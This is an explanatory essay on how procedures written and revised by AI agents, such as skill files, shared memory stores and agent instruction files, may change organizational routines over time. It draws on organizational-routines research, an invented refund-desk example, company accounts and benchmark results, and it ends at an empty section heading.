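# How procedures written by AI agents could change organizational routines over time

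## Routines, written procedures and unwritten know-how

An organizational routine is a recognizable, repeated pattern of interdependent actions carried out by several people. Examples include hiring someone, setting prices, collecting garbage and shipping orders. Organizations usually also keep operating procedures, which are written instructions for doing a piece of work. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of them. AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work with tools and some independence) now write and revise some of these procedures, and other agents follow them. There is little direct evidence of how this affects an organization's routines over months or years, so this section starts with research on human organizations, which goes back more than a century, and first explains the difference between a routine and the document that describes it.

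### Document, shared idea, performance

A routine is usually defined as a recurring pattern of interdependent actions carried out by several actors. *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) introduced this definition while arguing against the traditional view that routines make organizations inert. The definition excludes one clerk's private habit, which involves only one actor, and a one-time rescue of a lost shipment, which does not recur.

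Feldman and Pentland then separated two aspects of a routine, using terms borrowed from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The ostensive aspect, or in plainer terms the shared idea, is people's general idea of how the work goes. The performative aspect, or performance, is what particular people did at a particular time and place. The idea may not be fully shared, since each participant's understanding depends on their role and viewpoint. A warehouse worker and an accountant, for example, may picture the same returns process quite differently. A routine needs both aspects because people rely on the idea to recognize and repeat the pattern, and the work gets done only through performances.

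A written procedure is different from a routine. *What Is Routine Dynamics?* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2021) notes that routines have long been confused with the documents that describe them. To clear up the confusion, Pentland and Feldman at first treated documents as outside influences on the routine. Luciana D'Adderio later treated them as part of the routine again, arguing that a written rule affects what people do only when enough else supports it, including the software, the tools and the intentions of those involved. So a routine may stay the same after a manager rewrites the document, and it can also change for years without anyone editing the document.

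When a written procedure and actual practice seem to match, staff may have created that appearance. In 1983 the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied an office procedure for filing in triplicate, with seven clearly defined steps. According to Feldman and colleagues' account of the study, real cases quickly became more complicated, and the staff had to use their practical sense to make it look, in the end, as if they had followed the steps in order. Someone who read only the finished files could have learned little about how the staff had done the work.

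### From stored programs to changing patterns

In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Frederick Taylor proposed that managers should find the best way of doing a task by scientific study, instruct the workers in it, and supervise them. The Carnegie School, a group of scholars active from the mid-1940s to the mid-1960s, asked instead how people with limited time and attention make decisions. Herbert Simon argued that they rely on simple rules. In 1958 James March and Simon described routines as performance programs, which are fixed responses to a defined stimulus that people have learned over time and that spare them the search for alternatives. When an order comes in, for example, the clerk runs the order program. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) note that scholars who looked mainly at the stability of routines came to liken them to computer programs, although some of those scholars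 also saw routines adapt or mutate.

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that organizations largely "remember by doing". Each member of a firm knows a job, which includes having the skills and recognizing the signals that call for them, such as an invoice, a half-built car on the line or a colleague's glance. For example, a crane operator's ability to interpret the hand signal for "down a little more" is useless unless someone on the ground can see when to give it, and that person's skill is useless without the operator. The firm's memory therefore depends on the connections between people as well as on what each person knows, and regular use maintains it without anyone needing a description of the whole. Nelson and Winter also held that no exhaustive description can exist, because too much of the knowledge is of a kind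 its owners cannot put into words. Blueprints are a small part of what a firm has to remember, and once a routine is running, people may need them only to find out what went wrong when it breaks down.

This kind of memory is also selective. Levitt and March (1988) observed that routines preserve the lessons of experience but not the experience itself. A new clerk can learn that expensive parcels need a signature without ever hearing about the theft that led to the rule.

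Nelson and Winter also gave the field its evolutionary scheme, in which routines play roughly the part of genes. It has three elements:

- **Retention.** Firms tend to go on doing what they did before. A firm that opens a second plant uses the first as a template, and moves or trains people so that each role in the new plant has someone who knows it.
- **Variation.** Some new ways of working come from a deliberate search for something better. Others are accidents. An employee who alone knew how a job went leaves, and the successor rebuilds it from whatever clues are lying about. The copy is rarely exact, and Nelson and Winter called the result a mutation.
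- **Selection.** Firms with profitable routines can expand and repeat them, and rivals try to imitate them. Firms whose routines lose money must search for new ones or shrink.

Nelson and Winter expected undirected changes to routines to do harm on average, as biologists expect of mutations, because the parts of a complex system depend tightly on one another. An employee who is trying to improve a routine will do better than chance, but a change that seems an obvious improvement to one employee can cause trouble for another, and nobody in a complex organization understands the whole well enough to be sure it won't. They added that routines also work as truces between people whose interests differ, which gives those people another reason not to change the routines.

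Nelson and Winter supported these arguments more with everyday examples, earlier scholarship and formal models than with measurement inside firms. They said that the real work on what they called organizational genetics remained to be done. They also said that their scheme suits organizations that provide visibly the same service over long periods better than it suits research laboratories and consulting firms.

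Much of the later economic work treated routines as self-contained units that people execute as designed. Researchers in a field that became known as routine dynamics instead observed people at work. Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, described routines that changed because participants responded to the results of earlier rounds. Participants repaired a routine when it produced the wrong result, might expand it when it opened up a new possibility, and tried to improve it when it fell short of their ideals. These changes did not require an outside shock. By 2021 the field had more than forty ethnographies (close observational studies, usually of one or a few workplaces), along with simulations and experiments. Such studies are good evidence that human routines change from within and of how they do so, but weaker evidence of how often this happens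 across organizations.

*Beyond Routines as Things* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2016) warns against confusing variation with change. A routine can vary a great deal from one performance to the next and remain the same routine, and sometimes people have to vary what they do to get the same result under different conditions. The routine changes when people keep a variation and the pattern itself shifts. They may keep it for reasons that have little to do with the organization's interests, such as that it is easier, more familiar or more fun. They may not even notice that they have created a variation, because each of them sees only part of the work. A routine that looks stable is therefore "stable for now", and keeping it stable takes continuing effort. If a procedure's author mistakes an ordinary variation for a change in the routine, writing it into the procedure may cause that change.

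### Know-how that stays unwritten

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use in their work but have not written down, and often cannot. The idea comes from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who built a philosophy on the remark that "we know more than we can tell". In a workplace example that Nelson and Winter quote, Polanyi describes a Hungarian factory that imported a machine for blowing electric lamp bulbs. The machine failed to produce a single flawless bulb for a year, while an identical one ran successfully in Germany. Polanyi attributed the difference to knowledge that was essential to the technology but that nobody could define. This is only one anecdote, and a missing spare part could also explain the failure, but it shows how the concept can be used to explain very different results at two sites with the same equipment.

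Nelson and Winter gave several reasons why know-how is hard to write down. Some work, such as a tennis serve, happens too fast for anyone to follow instructions while doing it. People also rely on conditions they are unaware of. Most swimmers do not know that they stay afloat by keeping more air than usual in their lungs, so they could not tell a learner to do it. Similarly, a worker who depends on an unnoticed condition will not know what to do when it changes. A description can also be so detailed that the reader loses sight of how the details fit together. Finally, much know-how could be written down given enough time and a good enough reason, but nobody has found it worth the effort.

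Of Nelson and Winter's reasons why know-how stays unwritten, the time and effort of writing it down is the one most likely to weaken when an agent does the writing. If drafting takes little effort, notes that a busy supervisor would never have typed up become worth writing. This is an inference from their reasoning rather than a finding about agents. Their other obstacles would remain, such as identifying the conditions that staff depend on without noticing.

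On the same account, written instructions work best when the pace is slow, the setting is standardized and the work splits into simple parts with simple relations between them. Office work that arrives as a queue of similar requests comes fairly close to this, so it should suit written procedures. Gaps that remain in those procedures are therefore stronger evidence of the limits of written instructions.

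### A refund desk

In an invented example, four experienced staff members supervise the customer-refund desk of an online kitchenware shop. Agents handle the requests using a skill file, a saved text procedure (often named SKILL.md) that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Another agent maintains the file by reviewing the log of past cases and drafting revisions. A staff member reads each draft and accepts or rejects it. Acceptance leads to promotion, the step at which a proposed change to a procedure becomes the version everyone follows.

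The document is short. A customer can get a refund within 30 days of purchase. If the goods are damaged, the customer must send a photograph. Any refund request above $150 goes to a member of staff, and whoever closes the case picks a reason from a list.

The staff's shared idea of the work differs from this in places, though they do think the photograph is worthwhile. They want to pay honest customers quickly and take more time over people who claim every month. They also think the 30 days run from delivery, because customers can't return something that hasn't arrived. No one wrote that down because late parcels used to be rare.

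One performance of the routine takes place on a Tuesday in March. A customer reports that a glass teapot arrived cracked. She bought it 34 days ago and received it six days ago, and she has already thrown the pieces away. The agent on the case loads the skill file, finds that the request is late and has no photograph, and drafts a refusal. Because the teapot cost $160, the case goes to Dana, one of the four. Dana has seen two other breakages that week from the same carrier's depot, and the customer's message seems truthful to her. She pays the refund and picks "damaged on arrival". The case takes her less than a minute.

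The customer was not entitled to a refund under the document. Under the staff's shared understanding, she was in time but still owed them a photograph. Dana's decision matched neither, and it has not changed the desk's routine, since her colleagues would still ask the next customer for a picture. If asked, Dana could explain the depot, but she would probably find it harder to say what made the message sound honest. The log shows only a refund approved on day 34, with a reason code and no photograph.

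Among people, gaps of this kind often do no harm. Nelson and Winter pointed out that an organization can run smoothly while its members regularly break rules, since colleagues expect this and allow for it, and that coordination could suffer if some members suddenly returned to the official standards. Agents that apply the skill file to the letter do something similar. They have general training but lack the years of experience that Dana and her colleagues have at the desk. This is a good reason to bring the document closer to practice, and the agent that maintains it can use the log to do so. Its next draft might count the 30 days from delivery, which the staff would immediately recognize as what they had always meant. Or it might waive the photograph for late claims, which fits the log about as well, though nobody at the desk thinks that is the rule.

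A human author could make the same mistake with the same log. But that author would probably have worked a few shifts at the desk or would know to ask Dana, while an agent can ask her only if someone has set it up to do so. A person would also revise the document perhaps twice a year, while an agent can propose a revision every night. The question is how a routine changes over many such revisions when an agent writes the document.

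## How agents write and revise procedures today

Agents that maintain written procedures usually do so in a repeating cycle. An agent carries out tasks, and the system records the work. A second process, often another agent on a schedule, reads the record for lessons and writes or edits a procedure file. A test or a reviewer checks the change, and once it is approved, later agents load the new version. Products differ mainly in what evidence the second process gets and in who, if anyone, checks its edits. Most public accounts come from software companies describing their own tools, so they are weaker evidence of the cycle's effectiveness than of its design.

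### One turn of the cycle

Lloyd's *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills* gives an example from Warp, a company that makes tools for programming with agents. An agent sorts incoming bug reports and feature requests. Its skill file tells it to label each one as ready to implement, a duplicate or in need of more information. A person changes one label from "ready to implement" to "needs info" and comments that it is unclear from the request whether the new feature needs a setting. Once a day, a second agent reviews the sorted items, finds the correction and edits the skill file. As soon as someone merges the edit, the sorting agent starts using it.

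Dana left no comment when she overruled the document, so an agent reading the refund desk's log can see her correction but not her reason for it.

Warp's guide *Build a self-improving agent* recommends running the second agent weekly. The agent should look for changed labels, reopened items and explanatory comments, and work out from each correction a principle that would have prevented that kind of error. Warp prefers principles to specific rules because rules fail in situations their author did not foresee. The agent may edit only a companion file for one project, so the shared base file stays unchanged. It submits every edit as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it takes effect.

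Warp also offers a version that depends less on human corrections. In *The missing feedback loop for software factories*, Kodithala explains that scoring agents grade a sample of finished runs, 25% by default, using labels such as "clean" or "introduces needless complexity". Every few hours, another agent collects the failures, searches the transcripts for their causes and proposes edits, giving the evidence and expected effect of each. Warp merged more than ten of these edits in a few days. One followed a run in which an agent had taken 275 screen actions to check a one-line change to a web page's styling. Another fixed references to skill files that were missing from the agents' environment without the team's knowledge. Kodithala credits the loop with much of the recent improvement in Warp's own system, but this is a company's judgment of a product it sells, and the grades come from agents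 applying the company's own criteria.

The editing agent tended to add new passages while leaving old ones in place, so Warp now instructs it to redraft the whole file and delete guidance that no longer applies.

### Dreaming and memory stores

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, runs a service on which developers can build agents. These agents can keep memory stores, sets of files that persist between sessions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes how several agents can share a store with different permissions. For example, all of an organization's agents might have read-only access to a central store, while each user's own store stays open to edits. An audit log records which agent and session produced each memory. Developers can restore an earlier version or remove content from the history.

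Agents add to these stores as they work. Each addition is small and local, so after many sessions a store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*. Dreaming is a scheduled process that cleans this up. A dream reads a store together with transcripts of past sessions and produces a new, reorganized store. It leaves the old store untouched, so a developer who dislikes the result can discard it. Anthropic announced dreaming at a developer conference in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026) and still labels it a research preview.

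Developers choose whether the changes take effect automatically or only after a person reviews them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds that dreaming looks across sessions for things a single agent would miss, including repeated mistakes, a team's shared preferences and "workflows that agents converge on". The workflows are the most interesting of these for organizational routines because if several agents happen to do a job the same way, dreaming may record that way as the one to follow, even if nobody chose it.

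Dreaming also replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value. This works well for a warehouse address, but would work less well for a rule on whether a refund needs a photograph if the latest value came from Dana's exception.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) notes that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, summarizes the company's tests, some of which used the video game Pokémon Red. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps, spent much of its effort searching them and won one of the game's badges. The newer Fable 5 kept nine files, limited to strategies, plans and rules it had verified, and won four badges. Fable 5 is probably also a better player, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better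 notes. Memory helped less when Anthropic required a model to record only its failures than when the model chose what to keep.

In another run, Claude noted the wrong location for a building, trusted the note and kept falling into the same trap. Dreaming compared the note with the original session log, found the mistake and rewrote the entry, and Claude then got past that part of the game. Unlike the human routines that Levitt and March described, a system like this can check a lesson against what happened for as long as it keeps its session logs.

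The business results in Anthropic's announcements are self-reported by customers. Harvey, which uses agents for legal drafting, reported that completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests with dreaming. Rakuten reported 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory. Neither announcement gives the starting rates or explains how the customer measured completion or errors.

### A product with agent-written instructions

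*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI built an internal software product with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starting in late August 2025. The team's rule was that people would write no code by hand. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company. Codex also wrote the documentation, including the first version of AGENTS.md, which contains instructions for agents working on the project. People still shaped these instructions through a small set of existing templates that guided the initial setup, and later through engineers' review comments and users' bug reports.

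The team first put all the instructions in one large file. The file took up room that the agent needed for the task, outdated rules stayed in it, and people gave up maintaining it. The team replaced it with a table of contents of roughly 100 lines that points to a folder of more detailed documents. Automated checks confirm that these documents are current and properly linked. When a written rule was not enough to control what the agents did, the team turned it into an automatic check on the code. D'Adderio argues that written rules depend on this kind of support from software.

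A recurring "doc-gardening" agent looks for documents that no longer match the code's behavior and opens pull requests to correct them. This is sensible when a document is out of date. But if the code has departed from a sound rule, the agent's correction would change the documented rule to match the code, unless a reviewer noticed. The refund desk faces a similar risk when an agent revises the skill file to match the log.

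Codex also copied patterns from the existing code, including poor ones, which then spread. At first the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up, but it could not keep up with the agents' output. The engineers then wrote down what they called "golden principles", rules concrete enough to check mechanically. Under one of them, agents must use shared code packages instead of writing their own small helper functions. Agents now search for violations on a schedule and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute, and they then merge automatically. The account shows that the new clean-up saved the engineers' time, but its overall cost is unknown because Lopopolo does not say how much computing it takes.

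Review changed too, with agents taking over almost all of it. People may look at a pull request but do not have to. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work. This argument is easier to accept for an internal product than for a refund policy, since a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may not come back to have the mistake fixed.

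Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have, but nobody built the same product by hand for comparison. Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, noted in *Harness Engineering* that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. She also found that the measures OpenAI described were about keeping the code orderly, and she found no account of how the team verified that the product did what it should. Lopopolo acknowledges that the team does not yet know how well the structure of such a system will hold up over years.

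### How much freedom companies give

Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many firms let agents edit shared procedures. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found about two million publicly shared skill files, counting each source separately, but that figure does not show who wrote them or whether any organization relies on them.

Salesforce, the business software company, provides one of the more detailed accounts. Sechdeva, in *Closing the Loop*, describes a skill whose job is to write other skills. A weekly process collects the comments that human reviewers left on those skills, groups the ones that recur, and ranks them by frequency and severity. An editing agent then changes the skill-writing skill, with a limit of five improvements and 100 lines per round. The new version has to pass three kinds of test:

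- Agents must load the resulting skills for the right requests, with more than 80 other skills competing for attention.
- A script checks the format against 21 fixed rules.
- Language models grade the quality of the content.

If any result gets worse, the process stops. Otherwise a person reviews the proposal.

The process applied changes in only two of six rounds. Sechdeva takes this as a sign that the system had run out of things to fix. But three of the rounds stopped at an early gate because fewer than 15 skills had been merged recently, which could happen during a few slow weeks even if the skill still needed improvement.

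Salesforce changed its format rules before the seventh round. Reviewers flagged the same outdated guidance in five pull requests, and the process used their comments to correct it without anyone asking. At least some reviewers had therefore noticed the problem in individual cases, although Sechdeva writes that no one had noticed it except the system. The company already lets lower-risk files, such as evaluation data and bot settings, merge without a human reviewer, and it hopes eventually to do the same for its core skills. Without those reviewers, it would need another source for the comments that drive the process.

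Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes a similarly gradual approach inside the company's own teams. People review an agent's work closely at first, then give it more freedom on one type of task at a time, after repeated successes. One team had its agents compile a weekly report of "lessons & missteps" so they would not repeat mistakes. These accounts suggest that agents at some software firms now draft procedure edits quite freely, while human review before approval ranges from mandatory to none. Several of these firms sell agent tools, and they are probably ahead of the average company.

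### Files that nobody tested

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to measure how well agent-written procedures work compared with human-written ones or with none, which the accounts above do not show. The benchmark has 87 tasks in areas such as finance, office work, natural science and cybersecurity, and a fixed program checks whether each result passes. Agents attempted the tasks either without a skill file or with files that human contributors had prepared from public sources or their own expertise.

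Li and colleagues added a third condition for three combinations of agent and model. One agent received the task and wrote skill files for it, but was instructed not to solve the task itself. A fresh agent then attempted the task using only those files, with no access to the first agent's reasoning.

| Agent and model | No file | Self-written file | Human-curated file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
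| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents performed 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points worse with the files they wrote themselves than with no files. The human-curated files improved results by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

Li and colleagues then examined a small number of runs, chosen mostly for their extreme differences, to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini, the second agent never opened the file. An unopened file should have little effect on the score, so this does not explain why these two setups did worse than with no file. In the Claude Code setup, the two agents shared the same run, and in one case writing the file used up the run before the second agent produced anything.

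When the second agent did use a file, it could repeat a mistake in it. In a task that asked for the mass of a scanned object, the self-written file stated as a critical warning that the measurements were in millimeters, and it included a conversion by a factor of 1,000. The second agent ran the supplied script without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude, though every other step was correct. The human file had warned against assuming millimeters. Li and colleagues note that the benchmark's checker later began to accept the millimeter reading too, so the task may have been partly at fault.

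Even the clearest success for a self-written file was limited, because the file was in effect an answer key for one task. The agent that wrote it had worked inside the environment where the grading took place, and the file listed the exact items the checker would inspect.

The test is limited as evidence about workplaces in two ways. First, the human-written files came from the top quarter for quality. They averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills overall, so an ordinary human-written file would probably help less. Second, the agents wrote their procedures without ever having done the task, whereas Warp's and Anthropic's systems start from records of finished work.

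### Files that agents tested and revised

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, supplied that missing experience. Their system, built at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, first attempts a task and then turns a usable run into a skill file. If the file includes code with tests, the code must pass them before the file enters the library. Other files get a weaker check, such as a trial run. The system revises files that fail, and it attaches to each skill notes about how it has worked.

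On 75 SkillsBench tasks, the agent scored 46.95% without files, 53.42% with files it wrote from its own runs, and 59.67% with files written by humans. In the same study, Codex and Claude Code gained 2.7 and 1.8 points with files from their own runs. Files based on completed work therefore helped these agents slightly, whereas SkillsBench had found that files written in advance made results worse.

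The system produced a file for only 47 of the 75 tasks. On those 47, its files scored 85.24%, against 81.17% for the human ones. It got no credit for the other 28. The averages imply that the agent scored zero on those 28 tasks without a file and about 24% with human files. The human files therefore kept their overall lead by helping with tasks that the agent could not yet do alone, and that gave it no successful run to learn from. Lin and colleagues also retested each file on the task it came from, so the results show that a file can help an agent repeat a task but give less evidence about whether it would help with a new one.

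Some of the files helped a different agent, Hermes. Its score rose from 37.24% to 51.90% with files from MUSE-Autoskill and to 48.02% with human-written files. Files written by Codex did not help it.

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the strongest result so far for agent-written files. The system starts from a nearly empty file and improves it in rounds. An agent looks through transcripts of earlier attempts for the cause of a failure. It then drafts one or two new versions, predicting what each change will do and stating what result would prove the prediction wrong. The system tries the new versions on tasks. A second agent, which has not seen the first agent's reasoning, rejects versions that make no real change, that no agent ever opens, or that are unusable as written. The first agent then picks the version to build on.

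On 83 SkillsBench tasks, agents using files from this process of testing and revision had a pass rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for agents using human-curated files and 45.5% for agents without a file. Agents using files they had written without this process had a pass rate of 42.9%, again slightly below the rate without a file. All the agents used the same model, GPT-6 Luna.

The instructions for improving files are themselves a skill file, and the system used the same process to revise them. Without that step the result was 55.9%, close to the result with the human files. The original instructions let the author adopt a new version that scored no better than the old one if the change addressed a known failure. One revision required evidence from an actual run that the failure was closer to being solved. The share of tied versions that the author adopted fell from 83% to 54%.

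Testing probably helps so much because it adds information the author lacked. An agent that drafts a file from general knowledge can mostly write down what its model already contains. The agent that reads the file usually runs on the same model, so it learns little and may mistake a guess for an established fact. A trial run can reveal that the units were wrong or that nobody opened the file. In Nelson and Winter's terms, an agent that only writes produces variation without selection. This explanation is an inference, since Tao and colleagues' method differs from plain self-writing in several ways at once, but it fits their finding that more attempts help. On a subset of tasks, the pass rate rose from 47.5% when the system could try one new version to 82.5% when it could try up to eight. They had picked tasks on which the process was already known to work, so the gain elsewhere would likely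 be smaller.

The advantage over human files also varied by field. The revised files were far ahead in mathematics, at 92.0% against 40.0%, and clearly ahead in software engineering, but human files remained better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. The comparison favored the agent in one respect. SkillsBench forbids human contributors to tailor files to a specific task, while the agent could read the tests and reference solutions for its practice tasks. Improving one file also required processing about 8.7 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), most of them repeats that are cheaper to process.

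Tao and colleagues note that the method works only where a program can reliably score the result. The refund desk has no such program, but the shop could build one that replays old cases and checks whether a new skill file leads to the decisions staff made at the time. The program would then count Dana's teapot refund as correct, so a draft that waived the photograph for late claims would pass.

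## How a written procedure becomes a working routine

After a skill file passes its tests and goes into use, the people and agents at the desk still have to turn it into a routine. Field researchers rarely see a routine begin, so much of what they know about its first hour comes from a card game in which a computer can record every move.

### Forty hands of cards

Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, had pairs of people play a card game called Target the Two. It uses six cards: the two, three and four of hearts and clubs. Each player holds one card, which the partner cannot see. The other four lie on the board, two face down and two face up, and one of the face-up cards is in a spot called the target. On each turn, a player swaps their card for one on the board or passes. The hand ends when the two of hearts reaches the target.

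The players have to cooperate because each has a different restriction. Colorkeeper may swap with the target only if the two cards have the same suit, and Numberkeeper only if they have the same number. The pair earns a joint reward, which is larger if they finish quickly and in few moves.

Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs and listed what each pair did with one particular deal. Colorkeeper held the two of hearts but could not place it, because the target held the three of clubs. Five pairs solved this in four moves:

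1. Colorkeeper left the two of hearts face up on the board and took the two of clubs that was lying there.
2. Numberkeeper picked up the two of hearts.
3. Colorkeeper swapped the two of clubs for the three of clubs on the target, which was allowed because the suits matched.
4. Numberkeeper swapped the two of hearts for the two of clubs, which was allowed because the numbers matched.

Six other pairs divided the work the opposite way. Colorkeeper kept the two of hearts and passed, while Numberkeeper found the three of hearts and put it on the target. The target now held a heart, so Colorkeeper could finish. That took five moves. One pair had not finished after 20 moves.

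All these pairs had the same rules, which set out what each player was allowed to do but contained neither solution. *When is it good to feel bad?* (Stumpf-Wollersheim, Oehler and colleagues, 2023) reports that either player can place the last card in 27 of the 40 original deals, so a pair has to settle who will do it. In that study's version of the game, the experimenters discouraged talking, and players could use a card to signal to their partner instead.

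Cohen and Bacdayan looked for four signs that a routine had formed: pairs would get faster, the number of moves would vary less from pair to pair, the same sequences would recur, and players would sometimes use a familiar sequence when a shorter one was available. Their pairs did become faster and more regular. The experimenters then changed the task. In the version that Wollersheim and Heimeriks describe in *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, the players swapped roles without warning and had to place the two of clubs instead. Pairs kept following old habits in hands where those habits no longer fitted.

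Cohen and Bacdayan proposed that each player stores their part of the routine in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things such as riding a bicycle, which is largely automatic and hard to put into words. Cohen (2012) notes in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action* that procedural memory and routines both work fast, fade slowly and can misfire in a situation that only looks familiar. Experienced players readied their next card while waiting for the move they expected from their partner, which saves time as long as the partner makes that move.

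Egidi found that each player learned a few if-then rules. For example, Numberkeeper might look for the two of hearts if the two of clubs is on the target. Egidi doubted that players memorize whole sequences, because there are too many possible deals. The pair's routine came out of both players' rules, and neither player knew all of it. Someone who interviewed both players to write the procedure down would get two partial lists and still have to work out how they fit together.

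Later versions of the game support parts of this account. Wollersheim and Heimeriks tested 168 people, and when they merged the pairs into groups of four, the average time per move fell by 0.04 to 0.05 seconds with each hand, or 1.5 to 2 seconds over 40 hands. In *Target-the-Two*, Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022) had 480 visitors to an Italian music festival play both roles alone. Several of them kept using a practiced solution after it had stopped being the best one, so at least some of the habit forms in one person, without a partner. These experiments are good evidence that people can build a joint routine that nobody designed, but the games are short and have one clear goal, so they provide little evidence of how long such a routine lasts in a firm.

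An agent has nothing quite like procedural memory of its own past cases. If it starts each task afresh, anything it retains from earlier work must be in a file, in the surrounding software or in the model's training. This suggests that if the shop replaced the refund desk's skill file tonight, no agent would be slower or clumsier tomorrow because it was used to the old one, but Dana and her three colleagues would keep following the old pattern out of habit for weeks.

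### Designing a document and getting a behavior

*Designing routines* (Pentland and Feldman, 2008) uses the case of a failed software implementation to criticize a common way of changing how people work, which its subtitle calls "the folly of designing artifacts, while hoping for patterns of action". An artifact is anything people make to guide work, such as a form, a checklist or a program. Its designers can decide what is on the screen and in what order, but several people produce the routine, and each of them has to fit the new artifact into everything else they do. Pentland and Feldman therefore argue that assumptions suited to designing an object are poorly suited to designing a routine. A single failed project shows that a finished artifact does not guarantee the behavior its designers intended, though it cannot show how often this goes wrong.

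Studies that Feldman and colleagues reviewed in 2016 support the same conclusion. In one organization, managers tried to introduce the same controls everywhere, which led to many different local adaptations that no one had anticipated. In an intensive care unit, doctors who hand over their patients to a colleague go through the information in an expected order. Giving something out of order can signal that they need to discuss that patient for longer. A written procedure could easily include the order but leave out what a departure from it means. If software then enforced the order, the doctors could no longer use it to send that signal.

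Cohen retells a story from Graham Allison's book on the Cuban missile crisis in which people did obey the instruction. A shipload of Russian soldiers had orders to dress as civilians to avoid detection when they landed at Havana. They did so, then formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away. The order covered only their clothing, so they fell back on their drill for everything else.

### How closely agents follow the text

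One could expect the gap between written procedure and actual practice to close when agents do the work. An agent loads the skill file each time a task calls for it, while a clerk may have last read the manual in her first week. The agent has no older way of doing the job, and it doesn't get bored or cut corners to leave early. If an organization runs fifty copies, all fifty start from the same text. On this view, the agents' behavior would come to match the document, so rewriting the document would change the behavior.

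The opposing view is that agents also interpret, skip and improvise, but without the local knowledge that makes human improvisation useful. Liu (2026) offers a careful version of this view in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*. The logs of groups of agents show recurring patterns, such as planning, retrieving, solving, checking and combining. Liu accepts that these resemble routines, since they recur and coordinate tasks that depend on each other. But they lack what Liu calls "situated repair", which is roughly noticing that the usual way isn't working and fixing it on the spot, as Dana did when she paid for the cracked teapot. Liu argues that prompts, stored memory, tools, automatic checks and permissions hold the agents' patterns together, while trust, identity and a sense of responsibility help hold people's routines together.

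That argument is theoretical. Liu's experiments mostly test how best to arrange a group of agents, but some results hint at how well written step-by-step workflows perform. In one set of runs with commercial models, a single agent completed all 12 tasks adequately. A chain of agents that planned, solved, reviewed and combined completed 10 of 12, with slightly lower average quality (89.0 against 92.0). With two weaker open models, the chain did better than the single agent, at 76.2 against 68.6, over eight runs each. Agents can catch mistakes at each handoff but can also lose information, and there were too few runs to show which effect is usually larger.

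In the SkillsBench runs, one agent followed its file's mistaken unit conversion without question, while others never opened their files.

In the 2025 paper *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report using every keyword on a list, and counted each keyword as one instruction. When the list had 500 keywords, the best model included 68% of them. Models also tended to favor keywords that came early in the list. Including a word is much simpler than following most lines in an operating procedure, so the result mainly shows that length alone causes omissions.

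*SOPBench* is closer to the refund desk. It tests agents on operating procedures written for seven customer-service settings, using programs to check whether they met the required conditions before acting. Many of the strong models of the time passed only 30% to 50% of the cases, though some models trained to reason at length did better. Current models are much more capable and would probably score higher on both tests. Neither test followed the same agents over weeks of work, which would be necessary to see a routine form.

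Even very reliable agents can often depart from a long procedure. If an agent carries out each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 30-step procedure without a mistake about 74% of the time (0.99^30) and a 100-step procedure about 37% of the time. Human mistakes tend to differ from person to person, but copies of one model reading the same file may all skip the same step. If they skip it every time, the desk's routine no longer matches its written procedure.

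The two views are easier to reconcile by looking at what the text covers. Where an instruction is explicit, short and easy to check, such as the 30-day limit, agents probably do follow it more closely than an experienced clerk would. Where the text is vague or doesn't cover a situation, an agent still has to act, so it falls back on its general training, much as the soldiers fell back on drill. Agents can be quite inventive in dealing with obstacles. The one at Warp that took 275 screen actions to check a one-line change showed plenty of initiative but lacked a colleague's sense of how much checking the change deserved.

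If this is right, the model itself is part of the routine. The shop could switch to a newer model without changing the skill file, and the agents could start treating late claims differently because the new model fills the file's gaps in another way. Behavior may also shift within a single long case. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that agents are only moderately consistent in keeping to an assigned role over many turns of a conversation, and that standard theories of organization design do not yet account for this.

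### A truce that looks like waste

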